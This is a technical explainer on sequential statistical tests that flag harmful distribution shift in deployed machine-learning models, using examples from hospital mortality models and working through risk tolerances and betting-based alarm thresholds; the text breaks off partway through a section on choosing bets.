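# Sequential hypothesis tests for harmful distribution shift

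## Deployed models, changing inputs and statistical alarms

A sequential hypothesis test for harmful distribution shift is a statistical method for monitoring a machine-learning model after its release. It collects evidence about the model's errors as new cases arrive, and raises an alarm once that evidence shows, at a chosen level of confidence, that the model has become worse by more than its users accept. The method draws on two older fields. Research on distribution shift studies how the data a model receives after release differ from the data developers used to assess it. Sequential analysis, which goes back to Abraham Wald's work in the 1940s, is the branch of statistics for data that arrive one after another, where a decision can be made at every step.

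Developers usually test a model once, on a fixed set of cases, and the accuracy they measure reliably predicts accuracy on later cases only if those come from the same distribution. The distribution rarely stays the same, because hospitals buy new scanners, populations age, and new diseases appear. Many such changes don't reduce the model's accuracy, and the practical difficulty is to detect the ones that do quickly, without raising many false alarms.

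### A model moves to a new hospital

*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) describes models that estimate, once a day, whether a patient on a general medical ward will die in hospital within two weeks. The researchers built them from the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals, five academic and two community. Developers might train and assess such a model at the community hospitals, and an academic hospital might then adopt it.

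The model's inputs, X, are 91 items from the patient's record, such as laboratory results and blood transfusions. The label, Y, is whether the patient actually died within the two weeks. The source distribution is the joint distribution of inputs and labels among the patients on whom the developers assessed the model, here those of the community hospitals. Distribution shift is any difference between the source distribution and the joint distribution in deployment.

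To score the model one needs a loss, a bounded number (here between 0 and 1) that measures how bad a single output is. The simplest loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, though a hospital that fears missed deaths more than needless warnings can give the two mistakes different costs. The risk is the expected loss over a whole distribution:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)],

where f is the model and ℓ the loss. With the 0–1 loss, risk is just the error rate, so a risk of 0.08 means eight wrong answers per hundred patients in the long run. Risk belongs to a model and a distribution together. The same model, with no parameter altered, could have a risk of 0.08 at the community hospitals and 0.15 at the academic one. Nobody observes either number directly; developers estimate it by averaging the loss over a sample of patients whose labels they know.

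Statisticians classify shifts by which part of the joint distribution changes. Under covariate shift, the inputs change while the relation between input and correct label, P(Y | X), stays fixed. The community hospitals in Toronto admitted more patients from nursing homes. If two patients with the same record have the same chance of dying at either kind of hospital, the difference in admissions is only a covariate shift. Under label shift, the labels become more or less frequent while the inputs typical of each label stay the same. *Ensembling Shift Detectors* (2021) gives the example of pneumonia models, which are sensitive to seasonal outbreaks. Pneumonia is more common in winter but looks the same on an X-ray.

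Concept shift is a change in P(Y | X). *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* describes a mortality model trained on COVID-19 patients before vaccination, which would dangerously overestimate the chance of death once the vaccine was in wide use. Such a model has no input for vaccination, so the same inputs would now go with a lower chance of death. Real shifts often mix the types. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2022) points out that an epidemic changes how common a disease is, while mutations and partly effective drugs change its symptoms, which breaks the assumptions behind both covariate shift and label shift.

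The distinction matters mostly because labels come late or not at all. The mortality label takes up to two weeks. Mougan Navarro (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, separates monitoring before a prediction reaches its users, when no labels exist, from monitoring afterwards, when they sometimes do. In that first period a pure concept shift is invisible, since the inputs look exactly as they did before. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, conclude that covariate shift is the only type one can identify without labels. (Label shift usually disturbs the inputs too, but nothing in the inputs alone tells it apart from covariate shift.)

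### Hypothesis tests, once and in sequence

A hypothesis test is a rule for deciding between two claims about the process that produced some data. The test keeps the null hypothesis, for instance that the new hospital's patients follow the source distribution, unless the data provide strong evidence against it. If the test rejects the null, which in monitoring means raising an alarm, it accepts the other claim, called the alternative.

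A test can make two kinds of error. It can raise an alarm when the null is true, and the probability of this is the false alarm rate, or type I error rate. It can also fail to raise an alarm when the alternative is true. Power is the probability of avoiding this second error, so when power is low, the absence of an alarm is poor evidence that nothing has changed. The user fixes the false alarm rate in advance, often at 5%, and the power then depends on the size of the change and the amount of data. Many tests compute a p-value, the probability under the null of data at least as extreme as those observed, and reject the null when the p-value falls below the chosen rate.

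An ordinary test works on a fixed batch. The academic hospital would decide to wait for its first 1,000 patients, run the test once and read off the answer, and the 5% covers that single look. A sequential test instead returns "continue" or "alarm" after each new observation. Podkopaev and Ramdas define it by the requirement

P(the test ever raises an alarm, at any time t ≥ 1) ≤ δ, whenever the null is true,

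where δ is the chosen false alarm rate. The hospital can thus look after every patient, for years, and the chance of even one false alarm over the whole period stays below δ. Repeating an ordinary test gives no such protection: a 5% test run each day on fresh, independent data has about a 79% chance of at least one false alarm within a month.

### How ordinary shift detectors work

Most shift detectors in use are two-sample tests. They take a reference sample from the source distribution p and a batch from the deployment distribution q, and test the null p = q against the alternative p ≠ q. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) is the standard comparison of such detectors. Its title refers to the hope that machine-learning systems might give warnings where they now fail silently.

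Rabanser and colleagues' detector first reduces each case to a short list of numbers, because images and patient records have many dimensions and two-sample tests lose power as the number of dimensions grows. It then compares the two samples of lists. The methods they tried for the first step included principal components, autoencoders (networks that learn a compressed code for their input) and the probabilities that the deployed classifier assigns to each class.

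The second stage used two main tests. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test looks at one number at a time. It plots, for each sample, the fraction of cases at or below every possible value, and its statistic is the largest vertical gap between the two curves. With K numbers per case, the detector runs K tests and raises an alarm if at least one p-value is below α/K. This threshold, called the Bonferroni correction, keeps the overall false alarm rate at or below α. The other test, maximum mean discrepancy, handles all the numbers jointly. It uses a similarity function called a kernel to compare how similar cases are within each sample with how similar they are across the two samples. To obtain a p-value, one shuffles the cases between the samples many times and counts how often the shuffled samples differ at least as much as the real ones.

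Rabanser and colleagues applied these detectors to two sets of small images, handwritten digits (MNIST) and photographs of objects (CIFAR-10), after changes such as adding noise, rotating images and removing examples of one class. Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on the classifier's own output probabilities did best overall. Every deployed classifier already produces such outputs, and the tests need no labels. But many different inputs lead to the same output, so the tests can miss a shift in the inputs. Subasri and colleagues also compared model outputs for their mortality model, using maximum mean discrepancy as the test.

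### Why an alarm carries little information about damage

The share of men among the patients is close to one half at both kinds of hospital. With n patients from each, a standard 5% test raises an alarm when the two observed shares differ by more than about 1.96 × √(0.5/n). That threshold is 9.8 percentage points for 200 patients, about one point for 20,000, and about a tenth of a point for two million. Random fluctuation between samples shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, while a real difference between the distributions stays the same size, so any difference the test is sensitive to will exceed the threshold once n is large enough. Because no two hospitals have exactly the same patients, the null hypothesis of a two-sample test is almost always false, and with enough patients the test will reject it.

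Experiments show the same dependence on sample size. Averaged over all the shifts that Rabanser and colleagues simulated, their best detector caught 19% with 10 new samples and 79% with 10,000. For slight rotations, translations and zooms of the images, detection rose from zero to 93%. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar effect in a hospital's chest X-rays. The researchers gradually increased the share of male patients in the new batch. With the same changes in patient mix, a detector using 500 images never reached significance, while one using 4,000 did so at an increase of 40%. Larger batches also take longer to fill, as *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) notes, so the user of a fixed-batch test has to trade sensitivity against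 waiting time without knowing what shift to expect.

Some detected shifts are harmless. The official split of MNIST into training and test images is supposedly random, yet Rabanser and colleagues' detectors found a shift between the two sets, largely because the 6s lean slightly to the right in the training images. The p-value for the sixes was 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, but the shift did not harm the classifier. In another case, the source data showed objects photographed from one range of angles and the new data showed them from the opposite range. The detectors flagged this shift too, but accuracy did not fall.

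In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) applied a kernel two-sample test to 14 shifts in the inputs of pretrained models that classify tabular data. They called a shift benign if it lowered accuracy by less than about 4.8 percentage points. The test detected the seven harmful shifts at rates between 68% and 100%, but it also raised an alarm every time on five of the seven benign ones. On two of those five, the model had become more accurate, in one case by 9.4 points. A test that raises an alarm on nearly every shift will catch most of the harmful ones. In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) ran column-by-column Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on 137.5 million rows from an online retailer. The tests flagged every segment of the data, whether or not the researchers had put a shift there, because some columns resembled identification numbers.

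Input alarms can still point to real harm. In Toronto, the detector flagged the difference between community and academic hospitals, and a model moved from community to academic hospitals did perform worse on patients aged 65 or over. Its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived, fell by 0.05. For younger patients, the AUROC rose by 0.07 but another common measure of performance fell by 0.26. Whether the move did harm therefore depends on which measure one cares about, and the detector doesn't take that into account.

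Kore and colleagues are more favourable to input monitoring. During the first wave of COVID-19, their detector found a shift in the X-rays, though with a delay, while the classifier's AUROC barely changed. They take this as a reason to monitor inputs as well as performance, because an average over 14 diagnoses can hide a problem in one of them, and because software that extracts labels from radiologists' reports may go wrong when the patients change. Both points are fair, but they support using an input alarm as a prompt to collect labels and re-examine the model, not as evidence that the model has failed. Similarly, Rabanser and colleagues had already suggested having an expert label the new cases that look least like the source data and checking the model's accuracy on those.

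### Two demands on an alarm

Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that a warning method should detect harmful shifts while ignoring benign ones, and should allow continuous monitoring without raising the false alarm rate. They call a shift of any type harmful if it raises the model's risk by more than a tolerance the user sets beforehand.

One of their illustrations shows that the size of a shift can be a poor guide to its harm. Two classes of cases form round clusters centred at −2 and +2 on a line, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the share of the second class drops from 70% to 30%. The best classification rule for the source data errs on about 2% of cases before this label shift and 3% after it. If the centres are instead at −1 and +1, so that the clusters overlap more, the same change of shares raises the error of the best source rule from about 14% to about 22%. With a tolerance of five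 percentage points, only the second shift should trigger an alarm. But the Kolmogorov–Smirnov gap between old and new inputs is 0.38 in the harmless case and 0.27 in the harmful one, so a test on the inputs would react sooner to the harmless shift.

The second demand rules out most of the detectors described so far, since their guarantees cover only a single test on one batch. Rabanser and colleagues left streaming data to future work. The effect of daily checks varies with the detector. In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) ran five detectors for 30 simulated days on data that never changed. With 50 cases a day, an industry index with a rule-of-thumb threshold raised an alarm on all 30 days, while the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raised one on fewer than one day on average. An operations team would soon switch off a monitor that raised false alarms every day. The study was small and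 used a single dataset, however, and the index failed more because of noise in small batches than because of repeated testing.

Earlier tests could either run continuously or ignore harmless shifts, but not both. The conformal test martingales of Vladimir Vovk and colleagues allow continuous checking, but they react to any departure from independent, identically distributed data, harmful or not. Vathy Kamulete proposed a test for adverse shifts only, which measures harm by how unusual the new cases look and runs once, at a fixed time. Podkopaev and Ramdas meet both demands by tracking the loss itself, which requires true labels for at least some of the cases seen in deployment, though these can arrive late.

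## When a shift counts as harmful

Podkopaev and Ramdas's idea of harm, a rise in risk beyond a tolerance, translates into a pair of hypotheses. With R_S for the source risk, R_T for the risk in deployment and ε ≥ 0 for the tolerance, the test decides between

H₀: R_T ≤ R_S + ε and H₁: R_T > R_S + ε.

The null hypothesis is true if nothing has shifted, or if a shift of any type lowers the risk, leaves it unchanged or raises it by no more than ε. It therefore covers far more cases than the null of a two-sample test. Setting ε = 0 brings back much of the two-sample test's tendency to flag harmless shifts, since almost any real shift changes the risk a little.

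Because the null hypothesis is "no harm", the test needs evidence of harm to reject it. One could reverse the hypotheses so that a rejection certifies the model as safe. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025) discuss this option in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* and point out that such a certificate holds for the future only if the distribution stays fixed, whereas monitoring is needed because the distribution may change.

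### Absolute rise, relative rise and fixed ceiling

The hypotheses above concern an absolute rise in risk. Podkopaev and Ramdas also give a relative version, where the null is R_T ≤ (1 + ε)R_S, and a version with a fixed ceiling c, where the null is R_T ≤ c.

An absolute tolerance suits a model whose extra errors do the same harm whatever its original error rate. Five percentage points mean five more wrong answers per hundred patients, which a hospital can weigh directly. But the same tolerance is too loose for a very accurate model, whose error rate could rise elevenfold, from 0.5% to 5.5%, before the null became false. A relative tolerance is better there. It also helps with losses whose units are hard to interpret, such as the Brier score, the squared difference between predicted probabilities and what happened. However, a relative tolerance can count a tiny absolute change as harmful.

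The choice between an absolute and a relative tolerance can change whether a shift counts as harmful. In the two-cluster illustration described earlier, the shift is harmful under an absolute tolerance of five points only when the clusters overlap. Under a relative tolerance of 40%, it is harmful in both cases, because the error grows by 46% when the clusters are well apart and by 59% when they overlap.

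A fixed ceiling on risk suits cases where a contract, regulator or clinical standard already sets the worst acceptable performance. For example, a user might want a warning once accuracy drops below 80%, whatever it was before release. A fixed ceiling doesn't require an estimate of the source risk.

### A label shift worked through

Podkopaev and Ramdas use the overlapping clusters to build an example in which everything can be calculated. Both clusters are Gaussian (bell-shaped) with variance 1. On the first axis, class 0 is centred at −1 and class 1 at +1. The second axis carries no information about the class. Class 1 now makes up 25% of cases at source.

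The best rule assigns each case to the class that is more probable at its position x. It chooses class 1 when 0.25·φ(x − 1) > 0.75·φ(x + 1), where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution. Taking logarithms reduces this to 2x > ln 3, or x > 0.549. The rule misclassifies 32.6% of class 1 cases and 6.1% of class 0 cases, so the source risk is 0.25 × 32.6% + 0.75 × 6.1% = 12.7%.

Under label shift each cluster keeps its place and shape, so the two error rates stay as they were and only their weights change. If π is the new share of class 1,

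R_T = 6.1% + 26.5% × π.

If the share falls from 25% to 10%, the risk drops to 8.7%, and if it rises to 75%, the risk increases to 26.0%. Both are label shifts, and a two-sample test on the inputs would eventually raise an alarm for either. With a tolerance of five points, the limit is 17.7%, so a shift becomes harmful when the share passes about 44%. This boundary is sharper than people's actual preferences. For example, Podkopaev and Ramdas themselves treat a slow drift that ends at 45% as benign, although the risk there is 18.0%, 5.3 points above the source risk.

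The example also shows that retraining may repair only part of the harm. At a share of 75%, the best cut would be −0.549 and, by symmetry, the lowest achievable risk is again 12.7%, so the whole rise in risk comes from using an outdated cut. At 50%, the old rule errs on 19.3% of cases and the best possible rule on 15.9%. The old rule's risk has risen by 6.6 points, which is harmful, but about half of that rise would remain after perfect retraining because the task itself has become harder.

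### Running risk and current risk

So far the deployment data have come from a single distribution. If the distribution can change at every step, there are two natural quantities to compare with the limit. The current risk, R_t, is the expected loss at time t alone. The running risk is the average since monitoring began, R̄_t = (R₁ + … + R_t)/t. Podkopaev and Ramdas test the running risk:

H₀: R̄_t ≤ R_S + ε for every t ≥ 1; H₁: R̄_t > R_S + ε for some t.

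Timans and colleagues test the current risk against a fixed ceiling:

H₀: R_t ≤ c for every t; H₁: R_t > c for some t.

Their R_t is the expected loss given everything observed before time t, so later cases may depend on earlier ones, as when a model's warnings change how doctors treat the next patients. Podkopaev and Ramdas assume the cases are independent.

One of Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations shows how much the current risk and the running risk can differ. The share of class 1 starts at 25% and rises by ten points after every 200 cases until it reaches 85%. With the same five-point tolerance, the threshold is 17.7%. The current risk passes it at case 401, when the share reaches 45%. The running risk includes the easier cases from the start, so it passes the threshold only at about case 945, when the share is 65%.

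If the current risk never exceeds a limit, the running risk never exceeds it either, but the running risk can stay below a limit that the current risk exceeds. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) makes this point with a forecaster who is worse than a rival in general but slightly better every Sunday. Rejecting the hypothesis that this forecaster is "never better" is correct, but it could mislead someone choosing between the two. Suppose that the limit is 17.7% and a model's risk is 12.7% from Monday to Saturday and 26.0% on Sundays, for a weekly average of 14.6%. If monitoring starts on a Monday, the running risk always stays below the limit, while the current risk exceeds it every Sunday. If monitoring starts on a Sunday, the running risk exceeds the limit on the first day, purely because of the starting date.

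A hospital accountable for its total number of errors over a year has reason to track the running risk. To decide whether to rely on the model today, it needs to know the current risk, which is harder to estimate because each moment may supply only one case.

### Rival definitions of harm

Ginsberg and colleagues wanted a definition of harmful shift that needs no labels. They start from the region in which a model generalises, which can be larger than the region its training data cover. In their example, a network trained on handwritten digits rotated by 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80 degrees was about equally accurate at every tested angle from −5 to 85 degrees. They consider a shift harmful if it puts many cases outside the region in which the model generalises. Because nobody can map that region directly, their formal definition uses disagreement between models. A covariate shift is harmful relative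 to a class F of models if F contains two or more models that each have a source loss of at most α and disagree with one another more often on deployment inputs than on source inputs.

This makes harm depend on F, sometimes strangely. In the Gaussian example, suppose the inputs shift to the distribution they would have if class 1 made up 10% of cases, but the relation between input and label stays as it was at source. The risk of the deployed rule falls from 12.7% to about 11%. If α is 15% and F contains only rules with a single cut on the first axis, every rule that qualifies cuts to the right of zero, where the new inputs are sparser. These rules disagree with the deployed rule less than before, so the shift is benign. But suppose F also contains a rule that copies the deployed one except that it assigns everything left of −3 to class 1. Its source risk is 14.4%, so it qualifies, and it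 disagrees with the deployed rule on 2.0% of the new cases, compared with 1.7% of the old. The shift now counts as harmful, even though the deployed rule is the same and has become more accurate.

Ginsberg and colleagues accept this dependence. They argue that if many rules fit the source data about equally well, nobody can be sure which one is right for cases further from that data, so more shifts should count as harmful. They also concede that a harmful shift can go uncounted when the true boundary between classes is a curve and F contains only straight lines, because the good models may all agree on the new cases and all be wrong.

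Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, relate this kind of harm, a rise in disagreement between models, to a rise in error. If the correct labelling rule belongs to the model class and has not changed, any rise in the model's error is also a rise in its disagreement with that rule. To infer a rise in error from a rise in disagreement, they require disagreement to grow by at least 2(κ + e). Here e is a small bound on source error, and κ bounds the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any one event. But "these two models disagree" is an event, so its probability can't grow by more than κ, and no real shift meets the condition. More disagreement is a reason to doubt the model's accuracy, but their lemma doesn't prove that the error rate has risen.

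Kamulete (2022), in *Test for non-negligible adverse shifts*, keeps the idea of a tolerable change but measures it with outlier scores, which measure how unusual each case is. The test compares the fractions of reference and new cases whose scores exceed various thresholds, and its null hypothesis is that the new sample is not substantively worse than the reference sample. The user decides what "worse" means by choosing the score. The score can be a proxy for predictive performance, which makes the definition close to Podkopaev and Ramdas's. A score based only on how unusual the inputs are defines harm differently, because a ward that starts to admit many patients over the age of 100 has more outliers however well the model predicts their outcomes.

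Some shifts are harmful only under the definition based on risk. Suppose a ward begins to admit many more patients of a familiar kind who have a 30% chance of dying. Every good model predicts that such a patient will survive, and is wrong three times in ten. The risk rises, but the records look ordinary and the good models agree. Conversely, a shift towards unusual cases that the model happens to get right is harmless under the risk-based definition, but may be harmful under both rival definitions. An early warning of such a shift can be useful, since the model may not keep getting these cases right. But it only warns that grounds for trusting the model are missing, so a user who wants to know whether the error rate has risen will get false alarms.

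### Cases that strain the definition

Average performance can hide harm to a subgroup. In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) imagine a model for unplanned readmissions that is 85% accurate in one hospital and 83% accurate in another. The two-point drop may not matter clinically overall, but if a tenth of the patients account for all of it, accuracy for them has dropped by 20 points. A test with a five-point tolerance on the overall risk will not detect this. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) criticize the averages that clinicians now check by hand for the same reason.

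The obvious repair is to apply the definition within groups. The null hypothesis becomes

E_T[ℓ | X ∈ A] − E_S[ℓ | X ∈ A] ≤ ε for every subgroup A larger than m,

where E_S and E_T are expectations at source and in deployment, ℓ is the loss, and m is a minimum share of the population. Some minimum is necessary, because a group consisting of a few unlucky patients can always be found. Singh and colleagues go further and split the rise within each group into a part due to changed inputs and a part due to changed answers for the same inputs, with a separate null for each, since the two call for different remedies. A side effect is that their method can flag a group whose total loss hasn't moved, if one part went up by eight points and the other down by eight. Their method also compares two fixed datasets, so it isn't a continuous monitor. A user who knows in advance which groups matter can run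 a separate sequential test for each, dividing the permitted false alarm rate among them.

Averages can also mislead in the opposite direction. When the share of class 1 rises to 75% in the Gaussian example, the model is exactly as accurate on each class as before, but its overall risk doubles because more people are in the class on which it performs badly.

Under concept shift, the same inputs have different correct answers. The definition based on risk covers this case without adjustment because the label is part of the loss. If vaccination makes a mortality model's old predictions wrong, R_T goes up. Ginsberg and colleagues exclude concept shift by assumption, and so do Nguyen and colleagues when they relate disagreement to error. However, using labels also means that faults in them affect the measured risk. If a hospital changes how it records a diagnosis, the measured risk may rise even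 if no patient is treated worse.

*Rare but severe failures.* If a model is wrong on 5% of cases and one case in 10,000 is a catastrophic error, a tenfold increase in catastrophes raises the error rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point, too little to exceed any ordinary tolerance. Podkopaev and Ramdas allow each class to have its own weight in the loss. With a loss of 1 for a catastrophe and 0.01 for an ordinary error, the risk in this example rises from 0.0006 to 0.0015, two and a half times as high, so the shift would count as harmful under a relative tolerance of 50%. The result depends heavily on the weights, however, and a fall in ordinary errors can still offset some of the rise in catastrophes.

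Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, replace the mean loss in the hypotheses with any chosen feature of the loss distribution, such as a quantile. The version they develop tracks the share of cases whose loss exceeds a threshold q. If the user sets q so high that only catastrophes exceed it, ordinary errors do not affect the comparison. This share is the mean of a 0–1 loss, so the existing tests apply to it unchanged. But the tolerance must be smaller when the event is rare, because five percentage points would be far too large for an event that should happen once in 10,000 cases.

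A limit on the rise in risk, whether absolute or relative, does not test whether the source risk was acceptable. Under such a limit, a model that errs on 30% of cases both before and after release has suffered no harmful shift. A fixed ceiling of 20% would flag this model, though the alarm would be evidence of a bad model and not necessarily of a shift. A ceiling also guards against slow decline over several versions. If developers measure a new source risk after every update and allow each version to deteriorate by five points, a model can go from 12.7% to 17.7% to 22.7% without breaking the rule. Using both a ceiling and a limit on the rise seems sensible wherever the stakes are high.

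### Who sets the tolerance, and on what grounds

In all these methods, someone has to choose the tolerance, because the statistics don't determine it. Dolin and colleagues want it to reflect a clinically meaningful drop in performance. Singh and colleagues ask a domain expert to set the tolerance and the minimum subgroup size beforehand, and warn that staff learn to ignore alarms when alarms are raised over negligible changes. Neither paper derives a tolerance from clinical consequences. The experiments mostly use conventional values. Podkopaev and Ramdas use rises of five and ten percentage points, and Timans and colleagues use a ceiling of 10%.

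A rough calculation can give a better threshold. Suppose that investigating and retraining a model is worthwhile for a hospital only if it prevents more than 300 wrong predictions, and that the model will be used on 6,000 patients before the next scheduled review. A rise in risk is then worth acting on once it exceeds 300/6,000, or five percentage points. With 60,000 patients, the threshold would be half a percentage point. The performance of whatever would replace the model can also help set a threshold. If doctors working without the model err on 20% of cases, withdrawing it makes sense once its risk exceeds 20%, which argues for a ceiling at that level regardless of the source risk.

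These calculations require someone to decide how harmful an error is, and the parties will disagree. A vendor who pays for retraining has reason to prefer a loose tolerance, while the patients affected by errors have reason to prefer a strict one. That is a reason to let clinicians or a regulator choose the tolerance, and to record it before deployment, since anyone who picks it after seeing the losses can make almost any shift count as benign. At present the question seldom arises. Dolin and colleagues cite a review which found that only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had any plan for surveillance after deployment.

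## Keeping false alarms rare under continuous checking

Once the user has set a limit on the risk, the monitor has to decide after each new loss whether the evidence justifies an alarm. The obvious method is to rerun an ordinary test each time on all the losses so far.

### Repeating an ordinary test

Podkopaev and Ramdas show in a simulation why this fails. Each observation is 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, and the goal is a lower bound on the mean that exceeds the true value of 0.6 at most 10% of the time. An ordinary bound, based on the normal approximation, is the average of the first t observations minus 1.28 × s/√t, where s is their standard deviation. A monitor with a ceiling of 0.6 would raise a false alarm whenever this bound rose above 0.6.

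When the researchers drew fresh samples for each size between 20 and 1,000 and checked the bound once on each, the error rate stayed at the intended level. They then followed 1,000 sequences of up to 1,000 observations each, recomputed the bound as the data arrived, and counted a sequence as a failure if the bound was too high at any point. The share of failures quickly passed 10%. With a bound based on betting, the method explained below, the failure rate stayed within 10% under both kinds of checking.

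The chance of a false alarm grows with each look at accumulating data, but more slowly than in the daily tests on fresh data described earlier, because successive looks share most of their data. With ten equally spaced looks at normally distributed data, a two-sided 5% test has about a 19% chance of at least one false alarm, compared with 40% for tests on ten independent samples. The chance approaches 100% as looks continue indefinitely, because the law of the iterated logarithm, a classical theorem about how far averages stray, implies that the error of the mean will eventually exceed any fixed number of standard errors. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018) note in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* that companies nonetheless often monitor online experiments continuously with methods meant for a fixed sample.

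The standard fix is to split the false alarm rate among the checks, as the Bonferroni correction does for several tests on one batch. Podkopaev and Ramdas tried two ways of splitting 10%, with a check after every 25 observations. The first halves the level at each check, to 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% and so on. This leaves so little for the later checks that the bound stops improving. Its margin settles at about 0.115, so on these data the lower bound would never get much above 0.49. The second makes the level of check i proportional to 1/i². That bound keeps improving, but after 1,000 observations its margin is still about 0.061, three times the 0.020 of a single test. With a check after every observation, the margin is 0.082. The betting bound was tighter than all of these.

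Splitting wastes power because it treats the checks as if their errors never coincided. A bound that is too high after 500 observations will usually be too high after 501 as well, and splitting counts that error twice.

### Betting against the null hypothesis

A better test keeps a single running measure of evidence and exploits the overlap between checks. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, describe this measure as the wealth of a gambler who bets that the null hypothesis is false. Take the simplest null, that the risk never exceeds a fixed ceiling c, and let z_t be the loss on the t-th labelled case. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1, and each case changes it as follows:

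W_t = W_{t−1} × (1 + λ_t (z_t − c)), with W₀ = 1.

The gambler must choose the bet λ_t, a number from 0 up to but not including 1/c, before seeing z_t. A loss above c increases the wealth and a loss below c reduces it. The gambler can lose at most a fraction λ_t × c of the current wealth on one case, so the wealth never becomes negative. The test raises an alarm as soon as the wealth reaches 1/δ, which is 20 for a false alarm rate of 5%.

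If the null is true, the gambler cannot expect to profit. Under the null, the expected loss on each case, given everything that came before it, is at most c. The bet and the current wealth are already settled when case t arrives, so z_t is the only random quantity left, and

E[W_t | past] = W_{t−1} × (1 + λ_t (E[z_t | past] − c)) ≤ W_{t−1}.

The inequality holds because λ_t is never negative and, under the null, the difference in the inner brackets is never positive. Applying it case by case from W₀ = 1 gives E[W_t] ≤ 1 at every t. Statisticians call such a process a test supermartingale; this report calls it a wealth process. *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022) points out that any product of non-negative factors is a wealth process if each factor has a conditional mean of at most 1, so other forms are possible. But Waudby-Smith and Ramdas prove that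 for the hypothesis that bounded losses have a given constant mean, every exactly fair game has the betting form above.

It is essential that each bet depend only on past data. Suppose the true error rate and the ceiling are both 5%, and a gambler who can see each loss in advance bets 2.1 on the failures and nothing on the other cases. Each failure would triple the gambler's wealth, and no case would reduce it. The alarm would come at the third failure, after about 60 cases, even though the error rate had not exceeded the ceiling. An analyst who adjusts bets after seeing their results makes a milder form of the same mistake.

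### Ville's inequality

A limit on expected wealth at each time doesn't yet limit the chance of ever reaching 20. The French mathematician Jean Ville supplied the missing step in 1939. For any wealth process, if the null is true,

P(W_t ≥ 1/δ for some t ≥ 1) ≤ δ.

*SCARCE* (2026), a paper on rare events, gives the full proof. Suppose the gambler quits on first reaching 1/δ, or after case N, whichever comes first. Quitting is equivalent to betting zero from then on, so the expected final wealth is still at most 1. Let p be the probability of reaching 1/δ by case N. The final wealth is at least 1/δ with probability p and is never negative, so its expected value is at least p/δ. Therefore p/δ ≤ 1, which means p ≤ δ. This holds for every N, so it also holds for unlimited monitoring.

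For a single time chosen in advance, the same limit follows from Markov's inequality, by which a non-negative quantity with a mean of at most 1 reaches 20 with probability at most 1/20. Ville's inequality is strictly stronger, as *Randomized and Exchangeable Improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's Inequalities* (2023) notes, because it covers the highest value the wealth ever takes. The alarm threshold is therefore 20 however often the user checks. The actual false alarm rate is usually below δ, because wealth tends to jump past the threshold and the game is worse than fair whenever the true risk is below the ceiling.

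### An example with a ceiling of 5%

Suppose a hospital wants an alarm if a model's error rate exceeds 5%, with a false alarm rate of 5%, and places a constant bet of 2.1. An error multiplies the wealth by 1 + 2.1 × 0.95, or about 3.0. A correct answer multiplies it by 1 − 2.1 × 0.05, or 0.895, so one error offsets about ten correct answers. The alarm sounds if there are three errors in the first five cases, four in the first 16, five in the first 27 or six in the first 38.

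Now let the true error rate be 15%. Since wealth grows by multiplication, its logarithm grows by addition, and the average growth per case is

0.15 × ln 2.995 + 0.85 × ln 0.895 ≈ 0.070.

The alarm sounds when the log wealth reaches ln 20, about 3.0. At an average gain of 0.070 per labelled item, that takes roughly 3.0/0.070 ≈ 43 items. The true average is a few items higher because the error that triggers each alarm pushes the wealth somewhat past 20, and individual runs vary considerably. When the true error rate is exactly 5%, the expected multiplier is 1, but the log wealth falls by about 0.05 per item on average. Wealth therefore shrinks toward zero in most runs, while a few runs with large gains keep the average wealth at 1.

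The bet of 2.1 comes from maximising the expected growth of log wealth. For a true rate p and a ceiling c, that growth is p ln(1 + λ(1 − c)) + (1 − p) ln(1 − λc). Setting its derivative with respect to λ to zero gives

λ* = (p − c) / (c(1 − c)),

which is 0.10/0.0475 = 2.105 here. With this bet, an error multiplies the wealth by exactly p/c = 3 and a correct answer by (1 − p)/(1 − c) = 0.895. These are the likelihood ratios between an error rate of 15% and one of 5%, so the best gambler ends up carrying out Wald's sequential probability ratio test.

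Maximising expected wealth instead would mean making the largest possible bet, close to 20. A single correct answer would then wipe out nearly all the wealth, and 85% of the answers are correct. Even a moderately oversized bet slows the alarm or prevents it. At a true error rate of 15%, a bet of 1 takes about 53 items to reach the alarm and a bet of 5 takes about 168, while with a bet of 6 the wealth shrinks.

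### When the true rate is unknown

A user who knew the true rate would not need a test, and a bet aimed at the wrong rate can be costly. These figures come from the same rough calculation:

| True error rate | Best bet | Items to alarm with the best bet | Items to alarm with a bet of 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0.63 | 371 | wealth shrinks |
| 10% | 1.05 | 145 | 304 |
| 15% | 2.1 | 43 | 43 |
| 30% | 5.3 | 9 | 12 |

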